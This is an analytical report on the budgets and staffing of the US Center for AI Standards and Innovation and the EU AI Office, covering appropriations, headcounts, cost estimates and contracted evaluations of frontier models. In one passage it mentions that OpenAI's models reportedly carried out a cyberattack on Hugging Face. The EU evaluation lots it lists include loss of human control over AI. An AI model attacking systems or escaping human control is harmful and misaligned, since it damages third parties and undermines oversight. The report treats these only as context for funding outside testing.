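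CAISI received the money with a long list of tasks. Instructions in the earlier House and Senate reports apply unless the final agreement departs from them, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), a guide from an association that represents social scientists. The House committee's instructions on Chinese models and the Senate committee's encouragement to test unreleased American models therefore probably still applied. The House committee had proposed $10 million and the Senate committee $6 million, each with its own tasks in mind, but the agreement provided at most $10 million for all the tasks.

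The House passed the package by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. According to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee, NIST's total rose to $1.847 billion, 60 percent more than in 2025. Part of the increase came from the return of projects for outside organisations. CAISI's maximum was $10 million, the same amount the institute had received two years earlier. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, that amount was worth about 6 percent less in 2026 than in 2024.

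CAISI also had less than a full year to spend the increase. The fiscal year began with a government shutdown on 1 October 2025, and the law that ended it provided only continuing funding until 30 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 5371*. The full appropriation became law a week before that funding expired, leaving a little over eight months of the fiscal year. If NIST waited for its spending plan before committing new money, it had less than seven months.

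Late funding does less harm at NIST than at agencies whose money expires in September, because NIST's research appropriation normally remains available until spent. NIST carried $145.7 million of it from fiscal year 2023 into 2024. CAISI could in principle carry over part of its $10 million. It could then spend well below $10 million in 2026 without losing any money, and spend more in 2027 than that year's appropriation.

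### Why NIST's figure is $11.0 million

NIST gives CAISI's current level as $11.0 million, $1.0 million more than the limit in the explanatory statement. The simplest explanation is that NIST adds about $1 million from its other AI money. The wording allows this, since the $10 million is for expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI and does not clearly limit what NIST may spend on the centre's existing work. The $55 million for AI is also a minimum, so NIST can spend more.

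Adjustments for pay and prices could account for part of the difference. NIST starts a budget request by raising the existing level to cover rising costs, which added 3.1 percent to the laboratory programmes in the 2025 request. One such increase would turn $10 million into only $10.3 million. Three in a row would produce almost exactly $11.0 million, but NIST would have had to apply them from the institute's first appropriation in 2024, even though Congress kept its research budget flat in 2025. Money left over from an earlier year is another possible explanation.

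Congress directed up to $10 million to CAISI in the statement, while NIST reports that the centre has $11.0 million. The two figures cover most of the same money, so adding them would count most of it twice. The 10 percent gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty over how much CAISI has spent.

### Staff and support from outside the budget

CAISI's budget isn't enough to work out its headcount. In the 2025 request, NIST expected 33 full-time equivalents to cost $5.7 million in pay and benefits, or about $172,500 each. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 58 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing, contracts or grants. If it instead divided the money as NIST had planned to divide the $47.7 million, only $1.2 million would go to staff, enough for about seven people. The true number could be anywhere between the two, or higher if other agencies lend CAISI staff.

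The staff figures in NIST's budget papers cover groups larger than the institute or CAISI. The 28 positions in early 2024 and the 44 that NIST requested for 2025 were for its whole AI programme. The loss of 420 employees by May 2025 and the proposal to remove 556 laboratory positions apply across the agency.

The House committee told NIST to report within 90 days of the act on the staff, resources and operational capability it needs to evaluate Chinese models and compare them with American ones. The President signed the act on 23 January 2026, so the report was due on 23 April. The report would show whether CAISI thinks it is limited more by money or by staff, but agencies send such reports to the committees and do not always publish them.

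Employees on detail (lent temporarily by another agency) may add to CAISI's capacity without appearing in its budget, because the lending agency often keeps paying them. Evaluators from other agencies who work with CAISI through the interagency taskforce may do the same. Ten such people working for a full year would cost $1.7 million at NIST's rate of $172,500 each, a sixth of CAISI's appropriation. There is no figure for how many people actually take part.

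In fiscal year 2024, NIST's research account also received $5.7 million for modernising information technology from the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. NIST's summary does not link the transfer to a particular programme, so it can't be counted as money for the institute that became CAISI.

The account's totals also leave out money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor production. NIST expected to commit $152 million of this money to semiconductor research in 2024. If another agency paid NIST for an AI evaluation, the payment would probably go through NIST's Working Capital Fund, which handles such work. The research account showed no such payments in 2023 or in the plans for 2024 and 2025.

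### How $55 million becomes CAISI's budget

The typical error with the 2026 figures is to report NIST's $55 million as CAISI's budget. The two sums are easy to confuse because both are for AI, the explanatory statement gives them in the same passage, and CAISI is the only part of NIST named there.

Treating the $55 million as CAISI's appropriation overstates it by a factor of five and a half. It also makes CAISI look similar in size to the UK's AISI, with its £60 million, and leads readers to think that Congress gave the centre a large increase in 2026. Adding the two sums to get $65 million is also wrong, because the $10 million is part of the $55 million.

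In *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a January 2026 press release for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the bill allotted "up to $55 million" for NIST's AI research and measurement. The advocacy group had campaigned for more NIST funding. MacKenzie correctly identified NIST as the recipient, but the bill made $55 million a minimum, not a maximum. Under his wording, NIST could have spent $20 million on AI and complied.

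A letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee that April, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), correctly describes CAISI's $10 million as part of the $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science. But it omits "no less than" before the $55 million and "up to" before the $10 million, so a reader would take the $55 million as a fixed sum and assume that CAISI was sure to receive the full $10 million.

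## The attempts to raise CAISI's funding from 2027

For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to about $27 million. The House Appropriations Committee proposed at most $15 million. By late November 2026 Congress had enacted neither, and a continuing resolution was keeping NIST, including CAISI, at roughly the 2026 level. Another House committee had approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI but not provide the money.

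| Proposal for 2027 | Type | All of NIST | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 level, for comparison | Enacted | $1,847 million | $11.0 million by NIST's count |
| President's request | Request | $854 million | $27 million, or $28.0 million in a later presentation |
| House Appropriations Committee, May 2026 | Appropriation | $1,300 million | Up to $15 million |
| Senate Appropriations Committee, November 2026 | Appropriation | $1.1 billion | No figure in the committee's summary |
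| H.R. 9363, June 2026 | Authorisation | Not covered | $20 million a year |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | Authorisation, withdrawn | Not covered | $100 million a year |

### NIST's request

In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requested an increase only for CAISI. It also proposed 13 reductions and one programme closure, which together would cut the agency's budget by 54 percent.

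The cut to NIST's own work is smaller than that percentage suggests. About $663 million of the $993 million reduction comes from one-off projects that members of Congress added for 2026. Without those projects, the budget would fall by 28 percent, from $1,184 million to $854 million. More than half of the remaining cut comes from ending federal support for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network that helps manufacturers. The laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, would lose 14 percent. Within them, quantum science would lose 32 percent and biotechnology 35 percent of their 2026 budgets, adjusted for rising costs.

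The AI line grows in two steps:

| | $ million | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 level | 56.000 | 93 |
| Adjustment for inflation | + 0.947 | 0 |
| Increase for CAISI | + 16.053 | + 34 |
| 2027 request | 73.000 | 127 |

NIST added the $16 million to CAISI's existing $11 million, for a total of $27 million. But in a presentation on 16 June 2026, Szakal and NIST's budget director gave the total as $28.0 million. Neither document explains the difference. The presentation shows an increase of $17.0 million, which is the growth of the whole AI line, including an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. CAISI's proportional share of that adjustment would be only about $0.2 million, so $27 million is the better figure. NIST's other AI work would stay at about $46 million.

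NIST's AI budget line for 2026 is $1.0 million above the $55 million minimum that Congress set. This supports the explanation that NIST used its own research money to raise CAISI's funding from $10 million to $11.0 million.

Of the new money, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, which NIST linked to free speech and "American values". NIST also wanted CAISI to analyse Chinese frontier models and track AI progress around the world.

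The 34 new posts are mostly technical. They include five for AI evaluations scientists, five for AI research scientists, four for research engineers or scientists, two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations and one for an "AI Standards Architect". NIST listed ten posts at $169,279 a year, 21 at $143,913 and three support posts at $77,771. It assumed no general pay rise in 2027.

NIST planned to spend the increase very differently from the one it had sought for its AI programme in 2025:

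| Type of spending | $ million | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.1 | 32 percent |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 | 18 percent |
| Other services from outside government | 2.1 | 13 percent |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.9 | 12 percent |
| Equipment | 1.8 | 11 percent |
| Grants | 0.8 | 5 percent |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 8 percent |

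In the 2025 request, 29 percent of the increase was for grants and 12 percent was for staff. The shift towards staff since then suggests that NIST wanted to do more of the work itself. NIST does not state how much of the money would be spent on computing, which could fall under several of these headings.

NIST measured the expected results by the number of reports CAISI would publish on its rapid tests and evaluations of frontier models. With the increase, it expected eight reports in 2027, ten in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029 to 2031. Without it, NIST expected four a year at first and five a year from 2029. CAISI's budget would grow almost two and a half times in 2027, but it would publish only twice as many reports that year as it would without the increase. From 2029 it would publish 2.4 times as many.

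The number of published reports is an imperfect measure of CAISI's work. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. If that restriction lasted, CAISI could carry out every planned test and still miss its target. The count also leaves out confidential work for developers and other agencies, and a short report counts as much as a long one.

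### The House and Senate committees

In a draft report dated 5 May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee proposed "up to $15,000,000" for CAISI's research, standards and testing. The maximum would be $5 million higher than in 2026 but $12 million lower than the request.

The committee told NIST to use part of the $15 million for a grant programme on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify where a chip is located. NIST would then have to write voluntary standards on the subject. The committee did not say how much the grants should total. Grants of $3 million would leave CAISI's other work, including testing, with $12 million, which is $1 million more than NIST says CAISI has now, while grants of $5 million would leave less than it has now.

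The committee also gave NIST 180 days to write a framework for securing AI systems throughout their use and to publish guidance on the risks of open-source models. It mentioned CAISI's work in the passage on the framework but did not assign either task to the centre by name. CAISI's staff would probably do some of the writing.

As in 2026, "up to" would allow NIST to spend less. The 2026 agreement set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole, but the House committee's instructions for NIST do not. They would require NIST to fund quantum science at its 2026 level or higher. By NIST's figures that level is $90.0 million, $28 million more than the administration requested. Yet the committee's total for the laboratory programmes, $725.4 million, is slightly below the requested $729.2 million, so NIST would have to find the extra quantum money within that total. It could easily do so by spending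 less on CAISI, which would have a maximum but no minimum.

The committee approved the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The bill also funds the Justice Department and NASA, so the narrow vote is weak evidence about support for CAISI, but it does show that the centre's money depends on agreement about much larger and more contested programmes. Anyone citing the $15 million as the committee's settled position would need to check the final version of its report, the House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026).

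Six months later, in mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills for 2027, including the one that covers NIST. The Republican majority's summary of that bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields that the money would support. The summary has no figure for CAISI, but the committee may still have proposed one, because summaries of an $81.1 billion bill seldom include sums this small. Any sum for the centre would appear in the NIST pages of the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

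The Senate text was a draft for a committee meeting, so senators could still change it. Even after a vote, it would only be the Senate's position in negotiations with the House. In the negotiations for 2026, the House committee's figure for CAISI prevailed. One precedent is weak evidence, but it makes the House's $15 million a more plausible outcome than the Senate's $27 million.

The administration's request is a weaker guide, since Congress rejected most of the cuts requested for 2026 and did not fund the AI increase NIST requested for 2025.

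### The continuing resolution

Congress had passed no regular appropriations bill for 2027 when the fiscal year began. A continuing resolution that President Trump signed on 2 September funds programmes largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). As of mid-November, the chair of the Senate committee, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

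Later that month, Congress still had to settle the overall spending totals, and the White House had already sent it a list of exceptions, known as anomalies, for another continuing resolution. An anomaly lets a programme spend at a higher rate than the resolution would otherwise allow, and would be the quickest way to give CAISI more money before a full appropriation. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* mentions only military anomalies.

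The delay from 1 October to 11 December is 72 days, about a fifth of the year. Funding for those days comes to $2.2 million at CAISI's 2026 rate and would come to $5.3 million at the requested $27 million a year. A full appropriation could still provide the whole annual sum later.

NIST's staffing plan already looks optimistic. It assumed that a quarter of the new staff time would go unfilled in the first year, as if all 34 people started on 1 January 2027. With the continuing resolution running into December and no sign of an agreement, few of them could start by then. If Congress still funded the posts in full, some of the money for pay would be unspent at the end of the year.

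White House decisions in the autumn did not remove CAISI's need for funding from Congress. CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office may affect what its officials work on and who sees the results, but neither a White House office nor an agreement between the White House and AI companies can appropriate money. The Commerce Department could move some money to CAISI from other programmes, within limits that the appropriations committees control. A White House body could also lend staff. Either step might increase CAISI's capacity without changing the sum that Congress set.

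### The authorisation bills

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and officially titled the AI Security and Innovation Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The bill would give CAISI a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with the same initials. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The total over the six years would be $120 million.

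Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He argued that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum, but then withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed and expected a better estimate by the time the bill reached the House floor. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop.

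The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million, but he did not want the funding level to endanger the bill's progress, a concern that had little to do with the cost of testing. The unanimous vote therefore shows broad support for a permanent centre but does not settle how much funding it should receive.

A version of the bill from 16 June also suggests that the committee was not fully confident in its $20 million figure. It would let the Commerce Secretary study whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the department (House Science Committee, 2026). The study would also recommend how much money the centre should have.

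Obernolte offered and then withdrew a second amendment that would have removed a limit on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. That limit could matter more than the dollar figure if it stopped the centre from filling specialist posts it could afford.

He is also preparing a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which he announced in January, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By June he was leading a draft framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Roll Call, its main parts are a legal basis for CAISI and for a national computing resource for AI researchers, safety provisions for frontier models, monitoring of AI's effects on workers, and federal override of many state AI laws. Opponents of the override could reject the package even if they support CAISI. H.R. 9363 avoids that problem,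 so it may be the easier route to a permanent centre.

None of these proposals would fund any testing. If H.R. 9363 became law in December and Congress then extended the continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year, CAISI would have a permanent legal basis and an authorised level of $20 million, but only about $11 million to spend. The appropriations committees would have to include the other $9 million in their own bill. They can provide less than the authorised level, and the House appropriators had already proposed $15 million before the science committee voted.

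Congress could also fund the centre without an authorisation law, as it did in 2024 and 2026, and could provide the full $27 million for 2027 this way. An authorisation would still give CAISI's supporters a number to cite when they argue with appropriators, and it would make the centre harder for a future administration to close. In January, Obernolte argued mainly for permanence because he thought it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency for similar work.

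### The debate over the right level

In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported giving CAISI a basis in law but said it should concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. In July he told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that it had to recruit experts who could earn much more in the private sector, and that he wanted them to come for "tours of duty" testing models.

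The two statements are compatible, since a standards body can also need more money. But the emphasis had moved towards testing, and the administration's request had moved even further in that direction. NIST wanted $11 million of the new $16 million for rapid testing, and only one of the 34 new posts has "standards" in its title. Someone who took Kratsios's January position seriously could reasonably question that division, and might prefer a smaller increase with more of it for standards.

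July was also a favourable time to ask for money, because OpenAI had disclosed that week that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte cited the attack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. The attack strengthens the general case for outside testing, but it does not establish how much money CAISI should receive or whether a larger CAISI would have caught the problem.

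*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios said at the same hearing, on 22 July, that overall federal funding for research would fall in 2027. In NIST's request, the increase for CAISI comes with cuts of $20.4 million to biotechnology and $4.5 million to cybersecurity and privacy. CAISI tests models for dangers in both fields and may rely on NIST's specialists in them. The cuts are much larger than CAISI's increase, so they were not made to pay for it alone, but they could weaken the expertise available to it, a risk that supporters of a larger CAISI seldom discuss.

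Of the sums under discussion, the $27 million has the most detailed public justification, with a list of posts, a breakdown of spending and a forecast of results. The $100 million is an estimate by a legislator who said he was unsure. Spending that much would also require a much larger organisation. If CAISI spent $100 million in the same proportions as the requested increase, it could pay for about 155 full-time staff. NIST expected its entire AI programme, including CAISI, to have 111 in 2027, even with the increase.

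Some evidence suggests that NIST would struggle to grow that fast. In fiscal year 2025 it had $51.0 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million to staff, contracts and other costs. It planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, more than that year's funding of $56.0 million, apparently by using money left over from earlier years. NIST lost staff and faced budget uncertainty in 2025, and it does not say how much of the uncommitted money was CAISI's. Even so, the 2025 figures support raising the centre's budget in steps, with $27 million as a more realistic first step than $100 million.

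Transformer argued in July that money was only one of CAISI's problems, alongside a lack of authority and influence. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government blocked them, but its results appear to have had little effect on the decision. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started.

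## Tracing the EU money through posts and programmes

The EU AI Office has no budget of its own, and the EU budget does not list its costs separately, so the costs given here are estimates. In 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, who would cost between €14 million and €26 million a year at the rates the European Commission uses for planning. Its AI safety unit, which evaluates frontier models, had about 37 of those staff and would cost €4 million to €7 million a year. The Commission also buys outside help with evaluations for about €3 million a year.

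### Where the money sits in the EU budget

The Office is a directorate, a layer of management inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. EU budget lines follow types of spending and programmes, not directorates, so the Office's costs have to be assembled from several lines. The most useful guide to them is the financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act:

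| Budget line | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| 20 01 02 01 | Officials and temporary staff at Commission headquarters and its offices in member states |
| 20 02 06 | Other administrative spending |
| 02 01 30 01 | Support costs of the Digital Europe programme, including some staff |
| 02 04 03 | AI projects under Digital Europe |

The Office shares all four lines with other parts of the Commission or other recipients, so treating the total of any line as the Office's budget would overstate that budget.

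The budget line that funds a post depends on the type of staff. The Commission pays officials, who are permanent civil servants, from its administrative budget. Digital Europe can fund contract agents, who work on fixed-term contracts, and seconded national experts, whom public authorities in the member states lend to the Commission. The experts' home employers usually continue to pay their salaries, so the experts cost the EU less than their work is worth.

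Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in 2025, gave an overall figure of €46.5 million for the Office's starting money, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The article compared this with the £100 million for AISI's predecessor. Both sums are start-up money with no stated period, not yearly budgets.

### The headcount since 2024

In early 2024 the Commission planned about 100 posts, to be filled by new hires or transfers. By 29 May it had raised that number, and the Office would employ more than 140 people when it started work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

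The office took much longer than that to reach 140 staff. More than a year later, Transformer reported just over 125 staff and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of 2025, which would have brought the total to about 160. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. She was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, who had asked about the EU's technical capacity after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Over 40 of the staff worked in the AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

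| When | Staff | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 | Plan for the whole Office |
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Plan for the whole Office |
| 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office |
| 2026, reply to Parliament | More than 140 | Whole Office |
| 2026, reply to Parliament | Over 40 | AI safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | 36 or 37 | AI safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | 71 | AI safety unit and compliance unit together |

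Sources from 2026 give three different sizes for the safety unit, known inside the Commission as A3. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 on 28 July. Days later the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), relayed a Politico report of 37 officials. Virkkunen's earlier figure of "over 40" may have included vacancies, trainees or people on loan, or the unit may have shrunk a little. A difference of four people would change the unit's yearly cost by less than €1 million.

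The combined figure of 71 comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If 37 of the 71 worked in the safety unit, the other 34 worked in the compliance unit.

For much of this period the safety unit also lacked a permanent head. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, filled in from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

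### How many of the 140 test models

Not all of the Office's 140 staff are testers, since about half work outside the two units that enforce the AI Act. The other four units' tasks include research, international relations and the EU's wider AI strategy. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* describes one unit that tracks investment, encourages businesses to use AI and supports AI factories, which are EU-backed centres offering computing power and other help to AI developers.

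The 34 or so people in the compliance unit enforce the Act, but their work is mainly legal. They contribute to investigations and prepare sanctions. That leaves the safety unit, where Virkkunen said most staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If the unit had 41 people, a majority could be as few as 21, and some of them would spend part of their time managing contractors or talking to developers.

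Counting all 140 as testers overstates the testing staff almost fourfold if everyone in the safety unit tests models, and nearly sevenfold if only 21 people do. It also makes the EU's testing team look larger than AISI's technical staff of 100 or more. According to Transformer, AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. AISI's technical staff should be compared with the safety unit's technical staff, and on that measure AISI's team would be at least twice as large.

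The Office can also draw on people outside its headcount. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and the Office may appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CONNECT, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. The 60 advisers are part-time, so adding them to the 140 employees would add a second error to the first.

### The 38 posts in the Digital Omnibus

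On 31 July 2026, two days before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the Office by "an additional 38 people". The number almost certainly comes from the Digital Omnibus. In its November 2025 financial statement, the Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time equivalents. It could move 15 from existing staff, leaving 38 to recruit. It planned to pay the recruits for six months of 2026, so a mid-year start fits AP's timing.

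All 38 new posts are for external staff on temporary terms. The 53 staff consist of five officials, 43 contract agents and five seconded national experts. The Office would move 15 of them from existing posts: five officials, eight contract agents and two IT or administrative staff. If those two are also contract agents, the new posts are for 33 contract agents and five national experts.

MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described all 53 as additional staff to be hired, but only 38 of them add to the Office's total headcount.

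Few of the 38 posts would be for extra testers of frontier models. The Omnibus makes the Office responsible for many more AI systems, including products that a developer builds on its own GPAI model and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. By 2028, the Office must also set up a regulatory sandbox where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The Commission requested the posts for these tasks, though it expected some overlap with model evaluations because the same company would often supply both the model and the product.

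The statement also shows what the expansion would cost in 2027, its first full year:

| Cost in 2027 | € million | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 38 new external staff | 3.85 | Digital Europe |
| 10 external staff moved from other work | 1.01 | Digital Europe |
| 5 officials moved from other work | 0.94 | Commission administration |
| Other administrative costs | 1.45 | Almost all from Digital Europe |
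| Operational spending | 0.50 | Digital Europe |
| Total | 7.75 | |

The first two rows divide the Commission's single sum of €4.858 million for external staff in proportion to the number of staff in each. About €2 million of the total pays for people the Office already had. The Commission planned to fund the rest, which pays for more supervision, without increasing the EU budget. It would take the 2026 money from Digital Europe's existing support budget and most of the 2027 money from the programme's AI projects, which would slightly reduce spending on AI development.

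Recruitment has probably been slower than planned. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in the compliance and safety units during 2027. These are probably the same posts as the 38, with the number rounded and the start delayed. Both sets are contract posts with the same purpose, and the Omnibus money reaches its full level in 2027. If they were separate, the Office would gain nearly 80 people, and nothing in the call suggests growth on that scale.

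The call has four job profiles: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist and paralegal. Only the technology specialists would run evaluations. The Commission did not say how many people it would hire in each profile, but an equal split would mean ten in each. Even the technology specialist profile includes economists, project managers and computer hardware experts. Contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six. The Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the next seven-year budget framework.

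The Office can also gain permanent posts through the Commission's annual transfer of 1 percent of its staff, about 330 people, to departments under particular pressure. РИА Новости's *ЕК увеличит штат в гендиректорате по оборонной промышленности, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Politico report, named DG CONNECT as one of the departments due to gain staff because of the AI Act, but gave no number for the AI Office.

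### An estimate of the yearly staff cost

The financial statement can also be used to estimate the cost of the Office's existing staff. The Commission budgeted €0.940 million a year for five officials, or €188,000 each, and €4.858 million a year for 48 external staff, or about €101,000 each. The external staff figure is an average across contract agents and seconded experts, whose costs differ. Planning rates like these normally include office space and IT as well as pay.

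The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The whole Office has 140 staff, the two enforcement units have 71 and the safety unit has 37.
- Everyone works full time, and no post is empty during the year.
- Existing staff cost the same on average as the staff in the Omnibus statement.
- The share of officials is unknown, so the table shows the two extremes and an even split.

| Yearly cost, € million | All external staff | Half officials, half external | All officials |
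|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Office | 14.2 | 20.2 | 26.3 |
| Two enforcement units | 7.2 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Safety unit | 3.7 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

The Omnibus statement mentions both officials and contract agents among the Office's current staff, so neither extreme is realistic for the whole Office. An even split is only a convenient midpoint. The July 2026 call offered only contract posts, and if the Commission staffed the safety unit the same way, the unit's true cost would be below €5.4 million.

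Pay scales provide a rough check on the higher rate. In September 2026 the EU's recruitment office was looking for 240 AI specialists as permanent officials, with pay starting at €8,911 a month, or about €107,000 a year, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. An average of €188,000 is plausible once it includes more senior officials, employer's costs and overheads. The 240 posts are for EU bodies in general, so they are weak evidence of the Office's own growth.

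The estimate leaves out computing, travel, contracts with outside evaluators, and the help the Office gets from the rest of the Commission, such as legal advice and translation.

### The contracts for outside evaluators

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety, funded by Digital Europe, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Before the competition opened, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value at €9.08 million. By July the estimate had risen to €9.33 million, according to a copy of the notice on a tender website, licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025). Both figures are estimates made before the bids arrived, and the signed contracts may be worth less.

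The tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, divides the work into six lots, each with its own contract:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
2. offensive use of AI in cyber-attacks
3. loss of human control over AI
4. harmful manipulation of people
5. sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way society uses AI
6. software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act as agents, meaning that they carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision

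For each of the five risks, the contractor first holds workshops with the Office to produce scenarios of how a model could cause harm and thresholds for when the danger becomes serious. The contractor then develops tests to measure how close a model comes to those thresholds, adds existing public tests, and writes a standard procedure for reporting the results.

The new tests will be private to the Commission. If the questions were published, developers could train a model on them and raise its score without changing the underlying ability. On request, contractors also carry out more complex work, including red-teaming, in which testers try to get round a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help.

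FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium for CBRN risks. Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The consortium also has three subcontractors. The contract runs for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming in the lot on manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. That project runs until the end of 2028.

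SecureBio (2026) said its part is to fit ready-made tests into the Commission's framework, including one of practical virology knowledge, and to write new tests for threats that existing ones miss. It will also measure how human experts perform, so that the Commission can compare models' scores with theirs. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI. Some of the same specialists therefore work for both the American and the European body, which may save effort, but both could have the same blind spots.

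If all the contracts last three years, €9.33 million comes to about €3.1 million a year, or an average of about €0.5 million for each lot. At the Commission's rate for external staff, €3.1 million would pay for about 30 people. The real number is likely to be smaller, because consultancies charge more than a contract agent costs and some of the money must go on computing and payments to study participants. Even so, the contracts could add a good deal to the capacity of a unit with 37 staff.

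Together, the safety unit's staff and these contracts would cost €6.9 million to €10.1 million a year. This is the closest available figure to an EU budget for testing frontier models, although it includes the unit's work other than testing and excludes any computing that the Commission buys separately.

The EU's yearly budgets may show the contracts as commitments of about €9 million in the year of signing, a figure easily mistaken for their yearly cost.

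### The investment programmes

The Office also helps to run programmes that invest in European AI, which involve much larger sums than its own running costs. One is InvestAI, which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced in February 2025. It aims to mobilise €200 billion, mostly from private companies, or about 10,000 times the estimated yearly cost of the Office's staff. The money is for computing centres and other infrastructure, and the Office cannot spend it on testing models or on salaries for its safety unit.

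Digital Europe is harder to classify because it pays for both AI development and supervision. Its line for AI projects supports AI development across the EU, but for 2026 and 2027 the Commission had also reserved €0.5 million a year from it for the Office's tasks under the Omnibus. Money from that line therefore belongs in the Office's running costs only if it pays for supervision, which cannot be determined from the line's title.

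Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has also paid for work that the Office may use. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04* reproduces a call for new ways to evaluate GPAI models, partly to support the Office's own evaluations. These grants go to research teams and are not part of the Office's running costs.

### The case for 160 supervisors

The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. It recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise GPAI models, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), which doesn't give the calculation behind the figure. The number needed depends on how many developers the Office supervises, how often it evaluates each model and how much of the work it gives to contractors. Until those assumptions are clear, 160 is better read as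 an expert recommendation than as a measured need.

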